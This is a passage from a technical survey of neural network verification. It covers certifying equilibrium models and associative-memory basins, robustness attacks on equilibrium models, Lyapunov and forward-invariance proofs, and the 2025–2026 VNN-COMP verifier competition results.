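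Craft can also cover a whole input space by splitting it into smaller regions. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 100 neurons, it certified the advice on 82.8 per cent of the relevant part of the space. The uncertified part lay mostly along the boundaries between different kinds of advice, but it also included an unexpected pocket in the middle of an area where the network provably recommends a strong right turn.

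### Certificates from polynomial constraints

A verifier can also work directly with the fixed-point equation instead of iterating. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, describe y = ReLU(v) exactly by the conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y(y − v) = 0, as E-Globe does. The equation then becomes a set of quadratic constraints on x and z. The verifier relaxes these constraints to a semidefinite program and maximises a rival class's score minus the correct class's score. For the second example, the relaxation gives the exact range of z.

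Chen and colleagues tested three methods of certifying a digit classifier with 87 neurons. The first bounds each rival class separately and took about 1,350 seconds per image. The second encloses all possible outputs in one ellipsoid and took 500 seconds. The third computes a Lipschitz constant once, which took 1,500 seconds, and reuses it for every image. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, the three methods certified 99, 92 and 24 per cent of 100 images respectively, whereas the bound ‖U‖/m certified none. At 0.05, the first method certified 24 per cent and the others certified none.

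For the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1, even ‖U‖/m was enough for 91 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that these networks are much more robust to ℓ2 than to ℓ∞ changes, but the ℓ∞ box with the same ε is far larger than the ℓ2 ball.

Müller and colleagues ran Craft on the same network. The table shows how many of the 100 images withstood their attack and how many each method proved robust, with the average time per image.

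| ε | Under attack | Semidefinite program | Craft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 98 in 1,388 s | 99 in 1.4 s |
| 0.02 | 98 | 92 in 1,187 s | 98 in 2.7 s |
| 0.05 | 75 | 24 in 600 s | 30 in 15.8 s |
| 0.07 | 42 | 5 in 388 s | 5 in 14.5 s |
| 0.10 | 8 | 0 in 214 s | 0 in 9.8 s |

At ε = 0.01, 99 images withstood the attack, and Craft proved all of them robust and was about 1,000 times as fast as the semidefinite program. At ε = 0.05, Craft was 38 times as fast, but both methods left most of the surviving images undecided. Craft ran on a graphics card, which may explain part of the difference in speed. Müller and colleagues also report that methods based on Lipschitz bounds, including Revay and colleagues' method, certify far fewer images.

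### Smoothing with a warm start

Randomized smoothing works for any classifier, including equilibrium models that have no guarantee of a unique fixed point. It treats the solver, run for a fixed number of steps, as part of the classifier, so it doesn't require a proof that the solver converges. Craft, by contrast, certifies the exact fixed point.

Randomized smoothing is slow for these networks because the solver must run separately for each noisy copy of the input. With 10,000 copies, Gao and colleagues needed 12.9 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 88 seconds for an ImageNet image. The copies are similar, so their fixed points are usually close together. Serialized random smoothing therefore starts the solver for each copy at the solution for an earlier one, and the solver then needs only a few steps.

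This makes the votes dependent. In the extreme case of a solver that never moves, every copy would repeat the first vote. Gao and colleagues correct for this as follows:

1. Count the votes for the leading class A, using the warm starts.
2. Choose a small random sample of the copies and run the full solver on them from 0.
3. From this sample, compute an upper confidence bound on the share of A's votes that the full solver would have given to another class.
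4. Remove that share from A's count and compute the radius as usual, with the permitted error probability divided between the two estimates.

Suppose A receives 9,900 of 10,000 votes and the bound is 2 per cent. The count falls to 9,702, and with σ = 0.5 the certified radius falls from about 1.1 to 0.9.

In the experiments, using three solver steps instead of 30 cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 12.9 to 2.6 seconds, while certified accuracy stayed at 45 per cent for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 23 per cent for a radius of 1. On ImageNet, with σ = 1, the time fell from 88 to 27 seconds, and certified accuracy at radius 1 stayed at 33 per cent. An ordinary 110-layer network did about as well on CIFAR-10, with 41 and 23 per cent at the same radii.

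Smoothing certified 45 per cent of images on an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, while Craft certified 29 per cent on the ℓ∞ box with ε = 2/255. For a CIFAR-10 image, the ball contains the box, so smoothing certified more images against a larger set of perturbations. But the networks differ, and the smoothing certificate has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong.

### Attacks on equilibrium models

An attacker changes the input x, which enters the layer at every step, and so moves the fixed point itself. The solver returns to a fixed point after a small disturbance of z, but this stability does not imply robustness to changes in x.

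In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) attacked general equilibrium models on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. A model with ordinary training classified 92.5 per cent of clean images correctly and none under attack.

A model trained on adversarial examples seemed far better, scoring 78 per cent on clean images and 80 per cent under a standard gradient attack. An attack that raises accuracy is suspicious, and the cause was the solver. It stopped after eight steps, when applying the layer once more would still have changed the state by over 75 per cent. The usual gradient formula assumes an exact fixed point, so the attack followed useless directions. Accuracy fell to 37 per cent when gradients were computed through a few explicit steps, and to 6 per cent under an attack that uses no gradients.

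Some of the robustness remains when the solver converges properly. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained equilibrium models of this kind and attacked them through the solver's intermediate states as well as its final one. Their best defence, which averages all these states, kept 47.1 per cent accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 48.5 per cent for an ordinary network of the same size. For a larger pair of networks, the figures were 51.7 and 52.2 per cent respectively. So adversarial training helps equilibrium models about as much as it helps other networks, and the fixed point adds no visible protection.

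### When there are several fixed points

The proofs for monDEQs require a unique fixed point, which many equilibrium models lack. Borisevich (2026), in *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*, gives a solver that follows one chosen fixed point while the input moves gradually from a starting value to the desired one. At each stage it uses bounds on the layer's derivatives to check that it has not jumped to another fixed point. It can pass a fold, where two fixed points merge and contraction arguments fail. The solver returns either a certified result or "inconclusive", and the proof checker Lean has verified the core of the mathematics.

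The guarantee is that the solver finds the intended fixed point, not that the label holds throughout a perturbation set. If a network has several fixed points, a proof about it must also specify the starting state as well as the input, which is unnecessary for a monDEQ. For example, the equation z = tanh(2z + x) has three solutions at x = 0, which are −0.96, 0 and 0.96. Plain iteration ends at 0.96 from any positive start and at −0.96 from any negative one.

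## Attractors and their basins

An associative memory needs several fixed points, because each one stores a pattern. The input sets the starting state, and the network updates that state until it settles, ideally on the stored pattern most like the input. If every state in the perturbation set lies in the basin of attraction of the right pattern, no perturbation in the set can alter the result. Proving such a network robust therefore means proving that a basin has at least a certain size.

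### The energy of a Hopfield network

The classic associative memory is the Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982. It has n neurons, each in state 1 or −1. A weight wᵢⱼ links each pair of neurons and acts equally in both directions, and no neuron has a link to itself. The neurons update one at a time. Neuron i computes

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ

from the states s of the others. It becomes 1 if zᵢ is at least its threshold θᵢ, and −1 otherwise.

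The network has to settle because of a quantity called its energy:

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ θᵢsᵢ.

If neuron i changes from s to s′, the energy changes by (s − s′)(zᵢ − θᵢ). A neuron switches from 1 to −1 only when zᵢ is below θᵢ, so the energy falls. When a neuron switches from −1 to 1, the energy falls unless zᵢ equals θᵢ, in which case the energy stays the same but the number of neurons in state 1 increases. The network therefore never returns to an earlier state, and since it has only 2ⁿ states, it must eventually stop changing.

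*Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk, 2025) turns this argument into a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts. If the neurons update in a fixed cycle, the network reaches a stable state after at most n·2ⁿ updates. This bound holds because the network can change state fewer than 2ⁿ times, and it is stable once a full cycle of n updates leaves it unchanged. For 100 neurons the bound is about 10³², so it guarantees that the network settles but gives no useful estimate of how long that takes.

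For other update orders, the Lean theorem requires the order to be fair, meaning that every neuron updates infinitely often. Textbooks frequently omit this condition, but the theorem is false without it. For example, if only neuron 1 ever updates and neuron 2 is in the wrong state for its input, the network never becomes stable.

### Convergence is not recall

A common way to store patterns is the Hebbian rule, which sets all thresholds to 0 and wᵢⱼ to the sum of pᵢpⱼ over the stored patterns p. Take four neurons and store (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). Then w₁₂ and w₃₄ are 2 and all other weights are 0, so neurons 1 and 2 copy each other, and so do neurons 3 and 4. Now flip the first bit of the first pattern and start from (−1, 1, 1, 1):

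- If neuron 1 updates first, it copies neuron 2 and the network recovers (1, 1, 1, 1).
- If neuron 2 updates first, it copies neuron 1 and the network reaches (−1, −1, 1, 1), which is also stable.

The wrong answer is the second pattern with every sign reversed. The energy falls from 0 to −4 in both cases, so the convergence theorem holds even though recall fails in one of them.

Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, lists further limits of the energy argument. The argument requires symmetric weights and neurons that update one at a time. If neurons 1 and 2 in the example update simultaneously, they swap values forever. The landscape can also contain stable states that nobody stored, such as the majority vote of three stored patterns.

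Random updates weaken the guarantee further. Cipollina and colleagues also formalized Boltzmann machines, in which a neuron's next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the network's energy. They proved that such a network approaches the same long-run distribution from every starting state. The input's effect on the network's state therefore eventually fades, so any guarantee of recall can only cover a limited time.

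### A basin that can be proved by hand

With one stored pattern p, a short calculation gives a basin that holds for every fair order. The weights are wᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ. Suppose k bits of the starting state are wrong. For any neuron i, at most k of the other n − 1 neurons are wrong, so

pᵢzᵢ ≥ (n − 1 − k) − k = n − 1 − 2k.

If k is less than (n − 1)/2, this is positive, so zᵢ has the same sign as pᵢ and the update puts neuron i into its correct state. No update can create a new error, so the same inequality holds at the next step. Once every neuron has been updated, the pattern is restored. A network of 100 neurons therefore corrects up to 49 flipped bits, whichever ones an attacker chooses.

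Storing more patterns shrinks this guarantee. Suppose there are m patterns and every two of them are orthogonal, meaning that they agree in exactly half their bits. Flipping k bits can then make the state resemble each of the other patterns by an amount of up to 2k, measured by the inner product. Including these m − 1 disturbances in the calculation gives the condition

k < (n − m)/(2m).

With 1,000 neurons, the network provably corrects 499 flipped bits if it stores one pattern, but only 49 if it stores ten. For the four-neuron network with two patterns, k must be below ½, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the network corrects even one flipped bit, and one was enough to cause a wrong answer.

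### Random errors and chosen errors

Results on the capacity of these memories usually concern random errors, which are much easier to correct than errors chosen by an attacker. In one of Dehghani's simulations, a network of 400 neurons storing 18 random patterns recovered one of them after 112 of its bits (28 per cent) had flipped. For 18 orthogonal patterns, the formula above guarantees recovery from only up to 10 flipped bits. The capacity of about 0.138n random patterns likewise describes typical behaviour in very large networks, and does not give a radius within which every error is harmless.

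*Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* (Hillar and Tran, 2014) gives guarantees of both kinds. A memory is r-stable if the network recovers it after any r of its bits are flipped. The network has one neuron, with state 0 or 1, for each possible edge between 2k points. Its memories are the k-cliques, the graphs in which k of the points are all joined to one another and there are no other edges. Two neurons have a positive weight between them if their edges share a point, and no weight otherwise.

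An edge in the clique shares a point with 2(k − 2) other clique edges, while an edge outside it shares a point with at most k − 1. Flipping r bits changes either count by at most r. A suitable weight therefore tells the two kinds of edge apart as long as

k − 1 + r < 2(k − 2) − r,

that is, as long as r is below (k − 3)/2. For k = 64, the network has 8,128 neurons and about 10³⁷ memories, and it corrects any 30 flipped bits. Hillar and Tran put the limit at k/2, or 32 bits, but for these weights the condition in their own lemma gives the slightly lower figure.

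Thirty bits are 0.4 per cent of the network. Hillar and Tran prove that, with suitable weights, the chance of recovering from random errors approaches 1 as the network grows, even if each bit flips with a probability just below one half. *Associative content-addressable networks with exponentially many robust stable states* (Chaudhuri and Fiete, 2017) points out that errors concentrated in one clique prevent such a network from recovering, even though they affect a share of its neurons that approaches zero as the network grows.

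A network can settle on the wrong stored pattern after a small error even when the patterns are far apart. Chaudhuri and Fiete built a network whose energy minima are the codewords of the Hamming code, an error-correcting code. Its seven-bit codewords differ in at least three bits, so after a single error the nearest codeword is always the right one. But the network can lower its energy by flipping a second bit, and then it settles on a wrong codeword.

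Chaudhuri and Fiete's remedy is to connect the neurons sparsely and at random to many small groups, each of which checks whether a few neurons form a permitted combination. A neuron flips if more of its groups are violated than satisfied. With suitable connections, an error violates enough groups for the network to locate it. They prove that the network corrects every pattern of errors up to a small fixed fraction of its input neurons, while the number of memories grows exponentially with its size. However, the memories have to satisfy the groups' constraints, so a user cannot store arbitrary patterns.

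### Certified basins in newer memories

Two memories from 2026 come with proved basins for continuous states. He and Li (2026), in *Associative Memory System via Threshold Linear Networks*, use neurons whose activations follow

dx/dt = −x + max(Wx + θ, 0).

The network is a chain of seven neurons with six attractors, and two neighbouring neurons are active in each attractor. A linear encoder turns a picture of a digit into a target state. A controller moves the network to this state and switches off. The network then settles, and a decoder produces the stored picture.

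To certify a basin, He and Li construct a region with flat faces that the dynamics never leave and that contains two neighbouring attractors. A plane divides it into the states that go to one attractor and those that go to the other. The remaining question is how much noise in the picture can push the target across a face or the dividing plane. If a face is the set a·x = b and the encoder matrix is V, so that a picture P has the target VᵀP, then noise of Euclidean length r cannot cross it as long as

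r ≤ (b − a·VᵀP) / ‖Va‖.

A linear program finds the largest r that satisfies this for all faces, but the method requires the chain structure. He and Li's method works for threshold-linear networks in general. It uses semidefinite programming to fit an ellipsoid inside the basin, but it gave smaller radii than the linear program on 108 encoders trained on digits.

In simulations, recall began to fail at about twice the median radius from the linear program. Some of this gap is avoidable. An attractor in the middle of the chain has a certified region on either side, and He and Li use the smaller of the two radii, although each is valid on its own. They also assume in their certificate that the controller reaches its target.

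*Oscillator-Based Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (Ogranovich, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that stores memories in the relative timing of oscillators. Each oscillator has a phase, the angle that marks its position in its cycle, and pulls its neighbours' phases towards its own. The oscillators form m rings, with neighbouring rings sharing one oscillator. In a stable state, the phase rises or falls by a constant step around each ring, or stays the same. A ring of five to eight oscillators has three such states, so m rings can hold 3ᵐ memories.

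The network provably returns to a memory whenever every phase starts within a certain angle of its stored value. The table compares this angle with the one at which recall began to fail in simulations of 400 rings.

| Oscillators per ring | Proved radius (radians) | Simulated radius (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The simulations used random disturbances, so an attacker might succeed with a disturbance smaller than the simulated radius, but never with one smaller than the proved radius. Unlike the bound for the Hopfield network, the proved radius does not shrink as the number of memories grows, because it depends only on the size of a ring. Larger rings tolerate more noise but need more oscillators for the same number of memories. The theorem assumes that all oscillators have the same natural frequency and that all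 connections are equally strong.

Dense associative memories are considered robust, but on much weaker evidence. The energy of a Hopfield network with Hebbian weights depends on the squares of the state's overlaps with the stored patterns. A dense memory uses a higher power, which favours the best match more strongly. If two overlaps are 0.6 and 0.5, their squares differ by a factor of 1.4 and their tenth powers by a factor of 6.

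*Dense Associative Memory Is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2017) reports that adversarial images made for low-power models failed to fool high-power ones. A harder test is an attacker who knows the high-power model and designs images against it directly. The experiments also do not establish a radius around each image within which the model's label stays the same.

### Conditions that a verifier can check

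The proofs above depend on the special structure of each memory. For a general network with the update x ← f(x), one can look for a Lyapunov function V, which is 0 at the attractor x* and positive everywhere else. If

V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x ≠ x* with V(x) ≤ c,

then a state that starts with V(x) ≤ c can never leave that region. Provided that f and V are continuous and the region is bounded, every state in it converges to x*, so the region is a certified part of the basin.

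If f and V are both neural networks, an ordinary verifier can check this condition. The difference V(x) − V(f(x)) replaces the margin, and the region replaces the perturbation set. The difference shrinks to 0 near x*, so even a slightly loose bound there makes the proof fail. Verifiers therefore often exclude a small neighbourhood of the attractor.

The Lyapunov task in the verification competition excludes the attractor by restricting each problem to a random ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Ladner and colleagues describe 80 such problems about a controller for a simulated quadrotor, with six inputs and 275 parameters in total. Each proof covers only one ring, and because a small ReLU network approximates the quadrotor's physics, the proof does not cover differences between the network and the physics.

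Often it is enough to know that the state stays safe, even if it never settles. This only requires a forward-invariant set that contains no unsafe state. In the competition's safety-certificate task, cersyve, a network defines the set, and the verifier must prove that every state in it satisfies the safety constraint and is followed by another state in the set. Kaulen and colleagues stress that the proof must cover the entire bounded state space instead of a small box around one input, so the networks are small, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

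Forward invariance covers all future times. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a related competition on neural network controllers, in which many tasks cover only a limited period. For example, a car must not come too close to the one ahead during the 5 seconds after that car brakes, and a cart on a spring must stay within bounds for 20 seconds. A proof for 20 seconds does not establish what happens afterwards unless it also shows that all the states have returned to the set they started from.

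The network z ← tanh(2z + x) from the previous section shows how forward invariance can protect a memory against a changing input. At x = 0 it has attractors at −0.96 and 0.96. If an attacker can set x anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2, interval arithmetic shows that one update maps the range from 0.5 to 1 into the range from 0.66 to 0.98. A state that starts between 0.5 and 1 therefore stays there, and so remains positive, even if the attacker changes x at every step. If the attacker could keep x below −0.53, the positive fixed point would disappear and every state would end up negative, so no such proof would be possible.

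In a neural differential equation, the network computes the state's rate of change rather than the next state. A region is then forward-invariant if the direction of change never points outwards at its boundary. *FI-ODE* (2022) trains such networks so that a program can certify this property, and applies the method to controllers and image classifiers.

### Attractors observed in trained networks

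Researchers have also found attractors in networks not designed as memories. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, so its output can be fed back in repeatedly. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (2020), Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler found that large autoencoders often converge to a training image when started from a different or damaged image. Their proof that training examples become attractors covers only autoencoders trained on a single example, and the evidence for larger training sets is experimental.

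A common way to analyse recurrent networks, which update a state at each time step, is to search numerically for states that the update hardly changes and then study the derivative of the update at those states. Sussillo and Barak popularised this method in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). If such a state is an exact fixed point and all eigenvalues of the derivative are smaller than 1 in absolute value, it is an attractor. But this does not show how large its basin is, and the search usually finds only an approximate fixed point.

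A bound on the derivative over a whole ball closes both gaps. Let ẑ be the approximate fixed point, and suppose that within distance R of it the update f shrinks all distances by a factor of at most ρ, with ρ below 1. If

‖f(ẑ) − ẑ‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)R,

then f maps the ball into itself, and by Banach's theorem the ball contains exactly one fixed point, to which every state in the ball converges. For z ← tanh(2z), take ẑ = 0.96 and R = 0.4. Then ρ is at most 0.7, and one update moves ẑ by 0.002, well under the permitted 0.12. Every start between 0.56 and 1.36 therefore provably converges to the positive attractor, although its actual basin contains all positive numbers.

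For an autoencoder of images, ρ is a Lipschitz constant over a ball in thousands of dimensions. Multiplying the layers' norms usually gives a value far above 1, so this test can fail even when every starting point researchers try returns to the attractor.

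## How large a network can be verified

The largest public test of verifiers is VNN-COMP, the annual competition that supplied several benchmarks in earlier sections. In the July 2026 edition, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters (trained weights and constants). But parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, because some networks with tens of millions of parameters are easy to verify and some with 70,000 are hard.

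### How the competition works

The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks, each a set of questions about related networks. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should total at most six hours, so a benchmark with 200 images allows about 100 seconds per image. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each team chooses its tool's settings and whether its machine has a graphics processor.

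On each benchmark, the best tool receives a score of 100 and the others receive a proportional share, so the 1,080 questions about small sentence classifiers count no more than the 18 about the largest network. A tool can score 100 without settling every question, as α,β-CROWN did on one set of difficult image classifiers after settling 38 of 60.

The table shows results that Ladner and colleagues report for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, which finished ninth.

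| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits the problem into cases. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Part of the gap is because it entered only 17 benchmarks. Still, most counterexamples appear to be easy to find, and the advanced methods appear to be needed mainly for proofs.

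The best tools now use linear bound propagation inside branch and bound, run on a graphics processor. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it scored within 3 per cent of the winner. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when seven tools competed on 16 main benchmarks. It scored 1,567 of 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430 and PyRAT with 1,228, and settled 2,575 of 2,699 questions.

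### Size and solved rates

The table gives the share of questions that α,β-CROWN settled, by proof or counterexample, on seven benchmarks. The 2025 figures come from Kaulen and colleagues. Time limits given as averages come from the 2026 time budget.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Inputs covered | Time per question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of flight states | 116 s | 100% in 2025 and 2026 |
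| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Whole input square | 10 min on average | 100% in 2025 |
| Road-scene generator with distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | Small ranges | 17 min on average | 100% in 2025, 95% in 2026 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one pixel, several or all | 20 min on average | 100% in 2025 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Box around an image | 100 s | 87.5% in 2025 |
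| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Box around an image | 100 s | 64.5% in 2025, 80% in 2026 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Box with ε = 1/255 | 100 s | 62.5% in 2025 |

Verifiers have become faster on the aircraft networks, which have 300 neurons each. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question.

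VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its 18 properties allow only one pixel to change. A convolution computes each neuron from a small patch of the image, so changing one pixel does not affect most neurons in the early layers. α,β-CROWN proved 17 of the properties and refuted the other. Kaulen and colleagues do not state how large the changes are, so this result does not show that VGG-16 is robust at the values of ε usual for smaller networks.

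The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers are residual networks (ResNets), in which some connections skip layers. Neither competition report gives ε for them. The random choice of images may partly explain the improvement on CIFAR-100 from 64.5 to 80 per cent, but chance alone would seldom change a rate on 200 images by that much.

### What drives the cost

For ReLU networks, the number of unstable neurons matters more than the total number. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is stable, but one can replace it with

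2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

This always equals z but contains two unstable neurons. A program called ReluSplitter similarly makes a network's stable neurons unstable without changing the network's function. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 78 per cent of a benchmark of these rewritten networks and their originals, and PyRAT settled 35 per cent. The networks had at most 625,000 parameters. The computation needed for a proof therefore depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself.

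The number of inputs matters because splitting input ranges is practical for a few inputs but not for thousands. More inputs also give an attacker more ways to reduce the margin. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and the road-scene generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Many of the lattice networks' weights are also zero.

A larger ε usually makes more neurons unstable, and Reluplex's proof for one input went from seconds to hours when ε grew tenfold. The MetaRoom benchmark uses very small perturbations, testing whether a classifier recognises an object after a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. In 2025, the best tools settled 99 or 100 of its 100 cases, on networks of up to 7.4 million parameters.

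Bounds get looser with depth because a relaxation error in one layer carries into every later layer. Training can compensate for this. The CIFAR-100 networks have 17 or 19 convolutional layers, but they were trained using CROWN's bounds so that their bounds would be tight.

Kaulen, who helped organise the competition, measured the effects of width, ε and training on six image classifiers designed to be easy to certify. For each classifier, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images.

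| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

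At ε = 2/255, widening the network more than doubled the undecided share and lowered certified accuracy. The wide network may still be more robust. If every undecided image were robust, its robust accuracy would be 74.6 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the standard network. At ε = 8/255, far fewer images stayed undecided despite the larger box, probably because training for a larger box produces networks with tighter bounds. Gaining that robustness greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

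### The kind of nonlinearity

*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) tested eight complete verifiers, mostly from 2022 or earlier, at their default settings on 79 image classifiers. The table shows the share of questions about handwritten digits at ε = 0.012 that at least one verifier settled. Max-pooling layers return the largest of several activations.

| Tools | ReLU | ReLU with max-pooling | tanh | Sigmoid |
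|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three that use graphics processors | 92% | 32% | 53% | 51% |
| Five that use ordinary processors | 77% | 1% | 93% | 97% |

Part of the difference comes from software support. Of the five tools that run on ordinary processors, only one accepts max-pooling and only one, VeriNet, accepts tanh. But VeriNet settled far more tanh questions than the tools that use graphics processors, so a smooth activation function need not be an obstacle.

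König also found that no tool was best in every case. On the ReLU digit classifiers, at least one of the three GPU-based tools settled 2,308 of 2,500 questions, but only 948 were settled by all three. Someone who runs a single verifier with its default settings should therefore expect worse results than the competition tables suggest.

A benchmark on traffic signs uses networks with a discontinuous activation function, which outputs 1 or −1 depending on the sign of its input, so a tiny change in the image can flip an activation. In 2025, the verifier α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the benchmark's 45 questions and did not prove robustness for any.

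### How the choice of questions affects the rates

A solved rate also depends on which images the benchmark's developers kept. For CIFAR-100, they removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, and left in about 18 per cent with known adversarial examples to check for false proofs. For the vision transformers, they removed the easily verified images and those for which a strong attack could find an adversarial example.

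Suppose plain CROWN proves 500 of 1,000 images robust and an attack breaks 300. The benchmark consists of the other 200, and a verifier that proves 125 of them robust has a solved rate of 62.5 per cent. Together, the methods have settled 925 of the 1,000 images and proved 625 robust, so the certified accuracy is also 62.5 per cent, but only by coincidence. A solved rate on filtered questions is useful for comparing tools, but it does not measure the network's certified accuracy.

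For the six classifiers above, for example, α,β-CROWN left only 5 per cent of all 60,000 questions undecided. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen selected ten questions per network, including three that had timed out and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN left 37 per cent of these 60 questions undecided, with an average time limit of six minutes.

### Why attention is hard to bound

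A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and represents each patch by a vector. Its attention layers update each vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from all the patches. The weights come from scores, and each score is the inner product of two vectors, q and k, that both depend on the image. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

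aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …).

Products are harder to bound than ReLUs because both factors vary. Suppose the query q and key k both equal a single input x between −1 and 1. The attention score is then x², which is never negative. Interval arithmetic treats the factors as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Even the tightest linear bounds on a product of two numbers in this range allow any value from −1 to 1 when both numbers are 0.

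Softmax introduces exponentials and a division. With two scores between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If a verifier bounds the numerator and the denominator separately, it gets a range from 0.07 to 3.7 instead. Rewriting the first weight as 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)) gives the exact range, but the verifier must also account for the weights adding up to 1. If both values in the weighted average are 1, the result is always 1, but separate bounds on the weights allow anything from 0.24 to 1.76.

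Splitting into cases helps less with products and exponentials than with a ReLU, which becomes exactly linear once its input has a fixed sign. Products and exponentials stay curved however often the verifier divides their input ranges, so each split reduces the error without removing it. α,β-CROWN includes GenBaB, a method for splitting on such functions.

The competition's two vision transformers are therefore very small, and VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters. One has two layers and divides a CIFAR-10 image into four patches, while the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Their developers also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed constants after training. The networks classify about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly. At ε = 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness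 for 125 of the 200 selected images in 2025, PyRAT for 83 and NeuralSAT for 67.

### Larger transformers and language models

The road-scene benchmark contains larger networks, with up to 68 million parameters, and some of them include vision transformers. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 21 of the benchmark's questions, nine of them with proofs. Each proof shows that the estimated distance stays close to the requested one over a small range of the five inputs. The published totals do not show how many of the nine proofs concern transformers or how large those transformers are.

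The competition's proofs about text cover much smaller networks. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled every box in the sentence benchmark, safeNLP, with proofs for 433 and counterexamples for the other 647. A counterexample is a point in the box, which need not be the embedding of any sentence. The classifiers have only 4,000 parameters, and as in the guardrail study, the proofs don't cover the language model itself. NeuralSAT's developers are working on enclosures for whole language models, and their 2026 paper *ZonoGPT* proposes one type for large GPT models.

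### Verifying a network in parts

To reduce the work of verifying a large network, compositional verification divides it into pieces and proves a property of each. Assume-guarantee reasoning does this with the two-part confinement proof from earlier, in which a region R of activations links the lower layers to the upper ones. In the worst case, a network with 40 unstable neurons produces 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, cases. If it is split into two pieces with 20 unstable neurons each, the total falls to about two million.

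The drawback is that a person or program has to find a suitable R. In the small network from earlier sections, the region h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2.4 was tight enough, but the box from interval arithmetic was not. When a proof fails because R is too loose, the verifier has to find a tighter R and try again. In a wide layer, a sufficiently tight region may need very many inequalities.

A benchmark about an aircraft taxiing on the ground applies the same principle to a whole control system. Its controller has 203,000 parameters and four inputs. The verifier proves that in each region of the input space the controller's output stays within a fixed error of a simple linear formula:

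Ax + b + l ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + u.

An analysis of the aircraft's motion can then use the formula and its error instead of the network. A larger permitted error makes the analysis less precise, but a smaller one requires more regions. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 questions in 2025, 59 with proofs.

### Larger networks at a price

Probabilistic methods avoid bounding the network's internal activations. Vanderbilt University's NNV tool and its successor, n2v, include a method based on conformal prediction, which derives a guarantee from random samples. In its simplest form, the method draws n random inputs from the perturbation set and records the smallest margin. The probability that another random input has a smaller margin is at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.1 per cent for n = 999. Obtaining the 0.1 per cent bound takes only 999 runs of the network, whatever its size.

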